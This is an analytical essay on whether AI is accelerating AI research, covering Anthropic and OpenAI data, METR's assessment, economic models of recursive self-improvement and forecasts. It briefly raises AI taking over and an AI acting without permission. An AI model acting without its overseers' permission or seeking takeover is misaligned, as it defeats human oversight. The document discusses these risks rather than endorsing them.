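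### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. By the company's figures, the amount of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024 and eight times as high by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups in real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.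 A company's actual training code leaves much less, because experts have already tuned it.

In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The starting gap was the difference between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

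Anthropic tested models' research judgement at moments in real sessions when a researcher had made a bad choice. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that models improved but were still far from replacing a researcher who is doing well.

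By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision has risen from 1 percent to 26 percent, though most of the work still needed closer supervision. This share is a better input for models of an intelligence explosion than a count of code.

In September, OpenAI published comparable data in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the main figures. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day, up from less than one in June. The number of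 experiments per active experimenter reached a record, though OpenAI had also given its researchers more computing power. Agents rarely did high-level planning. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

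OpenAI measured unaided success more directly in a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*:

| Work given to agents | Estimated share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours, October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
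| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

The difference between types of work is a real-world example of the weak links in the economists' models. An agent that monitors training runs well can't speed up research much if people still have to launch most of them.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at public prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. That figure measures usage rather than benefit. A closer measure of the benefit is what researchers said they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer in OpenAI's update was 40 percent of their team's staff. If output is proportional to the number of people, the remaining 60 percent would have to produce as much with agents as the full team would without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is surprisingly modest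 for people who run agents all day, though some of them may have assumed they could still use older agents.

### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

In a note from July 2026, Kwa worked out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for researcher uplift, meaning how much more a researcher produces with AI help. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If the two are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output is

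output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work raises output by a factor of √8, or 2.83.

One might expect the answer to change a lot if code and other work are harder to substitute for each other. Kwa found that it barely does, because researchers can move their time to whatever is holding them back:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
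|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, extra code is worth little by itself, so researchers would produce eight times as much only if AI had made coding so fast that they could still spend most of their day on other things. In the last row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code.

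The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa used one half because that was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is 8^0.3, or 1.9, if the share was 30 percent, and 8^0.7, or 4.3, if it was 70 percent. He acknowledged that a more thorough analysis should vary this number.

The added code may also be less valuable. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold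 increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Anthropic's code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and reached 5.8 times in the next quarter. His central estimate of researcher uplift from coding agents is about 2.5 times. He stresses that this is his own view and that others at METR disagree.

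Researcher uplift speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. The 1.7 estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's progress.

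The same rule casts doubt on Anthropic's staff surveys. In March 2026 the median of 130 research employees estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, a gain that large would already have slightly more than doubled the pace. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

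### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might stop it from continuing.

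METR's list of what it could examine, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training and running them, computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

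METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

#### The pace of improvement

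METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
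| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

According to the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its old pace. The 95 percent interval covers noise in the scores but not the possibility that METR chose the wrong way to analyse them. The overall judgement has a wider range because it also covers that possibility and draws on evidence that METR could not publish. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement.

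METR considered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to mark, so METR is less sure about progress on messier work. METR also lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

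#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors played a large part in late 2025. AI's effect may be modest or very large, depending on how much progress has sped up. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution makes progress 1.8 times as fast as it used to be. That figure falls to 1.24 times if the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, and rises to 2.6 times if it is 3 times.

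Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. They said it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

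Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the twelvefold figure may not be far off. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons backwards from a doubled pace:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms and data. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, the other part must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three.
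2. That part depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, and only researchers have become more productive, their uplift must be the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so sustaining it for several months takes still more, perhaps ten times.

This explains how a large uplift could produce a much smaller acceleration. But the second step squares an uncertain number, and the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling. If AI made software progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same step would give an uplift of about 2.3. The agreement with the Slack polls is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's figure would also mean that uplift had roughly quadrupled since Kwa's estimate for the spring, which is possible with better models but would need stronger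 evidence than this.

#### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months. It checked whether Anthropic was running out of algorithmic improvements, data, or computing power for training or experiments, and found no sign of a serious bottleneck in any of them. This was the least settled part of the assessment. METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more details and was not confident in the final result.

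Outsiders cannot check this or most of the other findings. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

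Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. That argument is reasonable for hiding a training method but less convincing for hiding total rates of progress, from which a competitor would learn much less. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models.

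The public evidence for a faster pace is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. Readers can see the scores and question METR's analysis, but they have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. METR deserves some trust here because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

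The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist made this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment appeared. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was responsible for most of the acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, an acceleration about as large as OpenAI's. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time, so Anthropic's could also be due to reasoning training.

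*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's reply to explanations of this kind, which is that a breakthrough, new data or a burst of hiring may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. Yet nostalgebraist reads the same index as showing that OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from agents. A lasting acceleration therefore doesn't show whether agents or one of these other factors caused it. METR may have better reasons in the redacted material.

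The future slope would be more informative, because reasoning training would steepen the line once, whereas growing help from AI would keep steepening it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, fits quite well. But dprkay guesses that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which would favour growing help from AI. There are too few models to settle the question, and dprkay allows that the pattern could be noise.

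A jump at Mythos Preview would complicate METR's account, since AI apparently did little to cause it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the model's main advances and concluded that they made these advances "without significant aid" from the weaker AI available at the time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this finding and adds that more training compute was another likely factor. METR's confidence about compute applies to the whole trend, so one model could still have had an unusually large training run.

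Hiring may have helped too. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one thought it was the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which is more sensitive to advanced mathematics. A company that concentrates on coding would then appear to improve faster on its own index. Todd still thinks Anthropic's index is the better one to watch, because a feedback loop would need coding ability first.

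METR's time horizons provide a partial check from outside Anthropic. They were doubling about every four months before the November update and about every 3.6 months in that update, which is only 11 percent faster. If the whole industry had sped up twofold since October 2025, the change would probably be much larger. But public models lag behind internal ones, and part of Anthropic's acceleration appears only in its unreleased models.

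I think a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, with AI as one of its main causes by October 2026. The evidence that AI alone doubled the pace is much weaker. Whether even a doubling would lead to a runaway loop is a separate dispute.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it plans to take as its models improve, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". By Cotra's account, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

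1. It observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

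In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below the twofold threshold, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered exceeding the threshold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

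Anthropic then stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it.

The policy's wording allows both positions. It compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it thinks may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would put the acceleration below twofold. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. However, the threshold counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A company that is already close to a doubling, sees no serious bottleneck and expects its AI to contribute more would struggle to argue that it is still below the threshold. Cotra's reading therefore seems better, even though the measurements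 are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's acceleration is above or below twofold. In his statement on METR's report, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

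## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself: the dispute in 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Suppose a company's software used to double in efficiency every six months, and AI tools cut that to three. If later doublings also take three months, AI has sped up research once. If they take 2.7 months, then 2.4, and so on, the loop may be accelerating by itself. That conclusion holds only if the company isn't also hiring more people and buying more chips, and AI companies have been doing both.

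Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to separate these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first published in July 2026. They asked whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone is enough to speed up progress, without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

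### The condition and how far current systems fall short

The model has three links. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if

r × c × e > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, but "effort" now includes computing power for experiments and for running AI agents, as well as people. The other two terms are defined using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The term c is the number of points gained when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, and e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point.

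Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They put c at 6.5, based on how scores rise with training computation, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They had almost no direct evidence on e, so they calculated the value needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each additional point therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research output by about 15 percent.

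Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, research effort would have to double every 4.5 points, but even on this generous estimate it doubled only every eight points.

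Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Its result depends heavily on two numbers. The first is the yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate only 1.5-fold for small training runs. The second is the effect on research as a whole, but the fourfold estimate is of people's productivity. Kwa put the gain in people's productivity at about 2.5-fold and the effect on research as a whole at about 1.7-fold.

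The table below shows the strength of the loop for each combination, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year. The loop is self-sustaining if its strength is above 1.

| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1.7-fold | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

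Only the most generous combination passes. In the bottom row, which best fits the model's definition of research effort, the loop is 2 to 12 times too weak. The real range may be wider, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew faster but efficiency did not, r is below 1.

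### Spurts and narrow gains

The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the computing power. If AI cuts the first process's use by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5 percent of its original level, so the system becomes about twice as efficient. Another hundredfold cut to the first process would reduce the remaining total by less than 1 percent. Progress would accelerate for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the second process too.

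Some methods can also produce only limited gains. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. AI probably helps most where people can check results with little compute, such as making models run faster, and least with new architectures, which take compute-heavy experiments to judge.

The acceleration could also be real but narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. If those grow quickly while broader abilities lag because suitable data is lacking, AI might improve at an increasing rate in programming and mathematics but not in medicine or management. According to the paper, this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that works for everything else.

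### Naam's estimate: five to ten times too weak

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the same model to reach a more sceptical conclusion. He argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

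A gap that large means a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With the paper's values for r and c, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, so effort would rise 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. That is close to the 1.7-fold rise in the bottom row of the table, where the loop is 4.6 times too weak. Naam's figure is therefore plausible for the period up to the summer, and the paper's smaller gap comes from a survey whose authors call its result very likely an overestimate.

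But both figures are averages over 16 points, and whether progress accelerates next depends on the most recent points. According to the paper, the benefit of each point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

METR's October findings at Anthropic suggest how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented but reasonable figures, that AI had multiplied research effort by 1.7 after 16 points and by 2.5 after 20. The loop's strength would be 0.30 over all 20 points, less than a third of the level at which it would sustain itself, but 0.63 over the last four. A company could therefore look far short of the threshold on average and be fairly close to it at the margin. Nobody outside the companies has the data to calculate the marginal figure properly.

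Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment has weakened this argument, although a pace that has doubled may no longer be rising. In November he replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cited the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They also estimated a model of the loop and, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

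METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also buy chips for experiments and for running agents. If that spending explains the acceleration, the acceleration is not self-sustaining in the paper's sense, even if AI made the purchases worthwhile. Dean Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, reports that two other sceptics of METR's study, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, posted criticisms, some about the redactions and some about spending on computing power, which seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

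### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Naam's November argument concerns how much research AI can do unaided. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares METR's time horizons with data on what agents do inside AI companies. He uses the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, which is stricter than the usual 50 percent. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours by this standard on METR's tasks. He calculates that the equivalent length in real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures the agent did not cause, such as those due to impossible requests and broken tools.

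Estimates based on capability scores and METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could easily explain.

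Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's figures also show that agents' success rate at least doubled between March and October, both on tasks that take humans two to four hours and on tasks that take four to eight. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones.

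Both descriptions can be right. One can fit a rough curve to these success rates by assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor whenever a task gets twice as long:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 4.6-fold |

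The first row relies on a long extrapolation, so its closeness to Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The pattern still shows that agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but only slightly more reliable at short ones. At 50 percent, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks but not stagnant.

Which row matters depends on the work. If a computer can check the result, a company can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so a 50 percent success rate is very useful. If checking the result means redoing the work, even 80 percent is too low. AI research includes plenty of both kinds of work. Naam's data are therefore a good reason to expect full automation later than the benchmark trend suggests, but they don't measure the strength of the feedback loop. Thousands of agents that work reliably for 16 minutes could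 still add a lot to research effort.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI automating coding and then research, and an intelligence explosion in 2027. On a scale like METR's, it projected that by late 2026 AI would be doing tasks that take people several months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year.

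The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now follows two main milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher that could take over AI research, and the second is a "top-expert-dominating AI" that could automate all white-collar work. After *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland came to expect the superhuman researcher around 2030, but in November 2026 he returned his median to 2027. The group's other forecasters also think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of the second milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the group's explanation that METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change.

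If METR is right, they say, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up this much at about 4 percent. Naam compares the same scenario with real-world task lengths and finds it more than 100 times too optimistic. A hundredfold gap is nearly seven doublings, which would take over two years if horizons double every four months.

So in late 2026, AI speeds up research more than *AI 2027* predicted but can reliably do far less on its own. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI helps them mainly as an assistant. This lack of autonomy also makes the scenario a less useful guide to what comes next, even where it got the pace right, because its intelligence explosion depends on AI taking over the research.

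Lifland's three-year revision relies heavily on one company, one index and evidence that the public can't see. Revising in that direction was still reasonable, because the finding surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and warns against treating it as the default.

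Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, may have made the most striking change of mind. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Where the experts divide

Experts give very different odds partly because they are forecasting different things. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and skilled generalist forecasters 8 percent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) gives at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, so someone could accept it and still doubt that progress would then keep accelerating.

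*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, comes closest to a joint view. Its authors include economists, people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion through software alone and that the existing evidence is consistent with that path. They think AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

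This judgement is careful, but its last part cites Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent evidence. Their 17-month timetable also begins only once AI does all the research. Based on METR's benchmark trend, they suggest that AI might complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. If the real-world tasks AI can complete stayed 33 times shorter than that trend implies, and their length doubled every three months, AI would reach this point about 15 months later, in the autumn of 2029. This considerable delay would not change the conclusion that governments should prepare.

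The deeper disagreement is about what AI research is like. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares it to mathematics, where AI went from failing at basic arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that in both fields AI can try ideas persistently, connect distant subjects and check the results. Smith quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work a week. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that 50 times as much labour with the same computing power would make research eight to nine times as fast.

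In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, takes the opposite view of the same work. It argues that AI becomes central to building AI, but that as a company adds agents and chips, more of the work goes into repetition and mistakes. It borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The argument is more plausible for choosing research directions than for optimising code, where a test quickly shows which attempts failed. The comparison with mathematics fits new training methods poorly, because they usually need an expensive experiment to confirm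 them and a proof does not.

METR's report led Lifland to change his forecast by three years, but Naam, who also read it, attributed most of the acceleration to other causes. More figures of the same kind would probably not resolve their disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would better distinguish between the competing explanations: how fast efficiency has grown inside the companies since 2024, how research spending divides among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper version is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

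### If the loop does sustain itself

Smith doubts that the answer matters as much as people in the debate assume. In about three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving famous open problems, and nobody called it an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields before long even at a steady pace. He also argues that slowing progress by half would postpone an explosion by only a few years, perhaps from 2028 to 2030. But two extra years could be valuable if people used them to test safeguards. Whether people can learn from one generation of AI before the next arrives also depends on whether progress is steady or accelerating.

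In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and may automate AI research. But they argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. A hospital, for instance, could get a far better model every month and still take years to change how its doctors work.

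Their argument would hold even if the loop were self-sustaining, as long as its effects had to pass through such institutions. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost at once, or about an AI that acts without permission. Institutions can also slow the loop itself by limiting its inputs. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.
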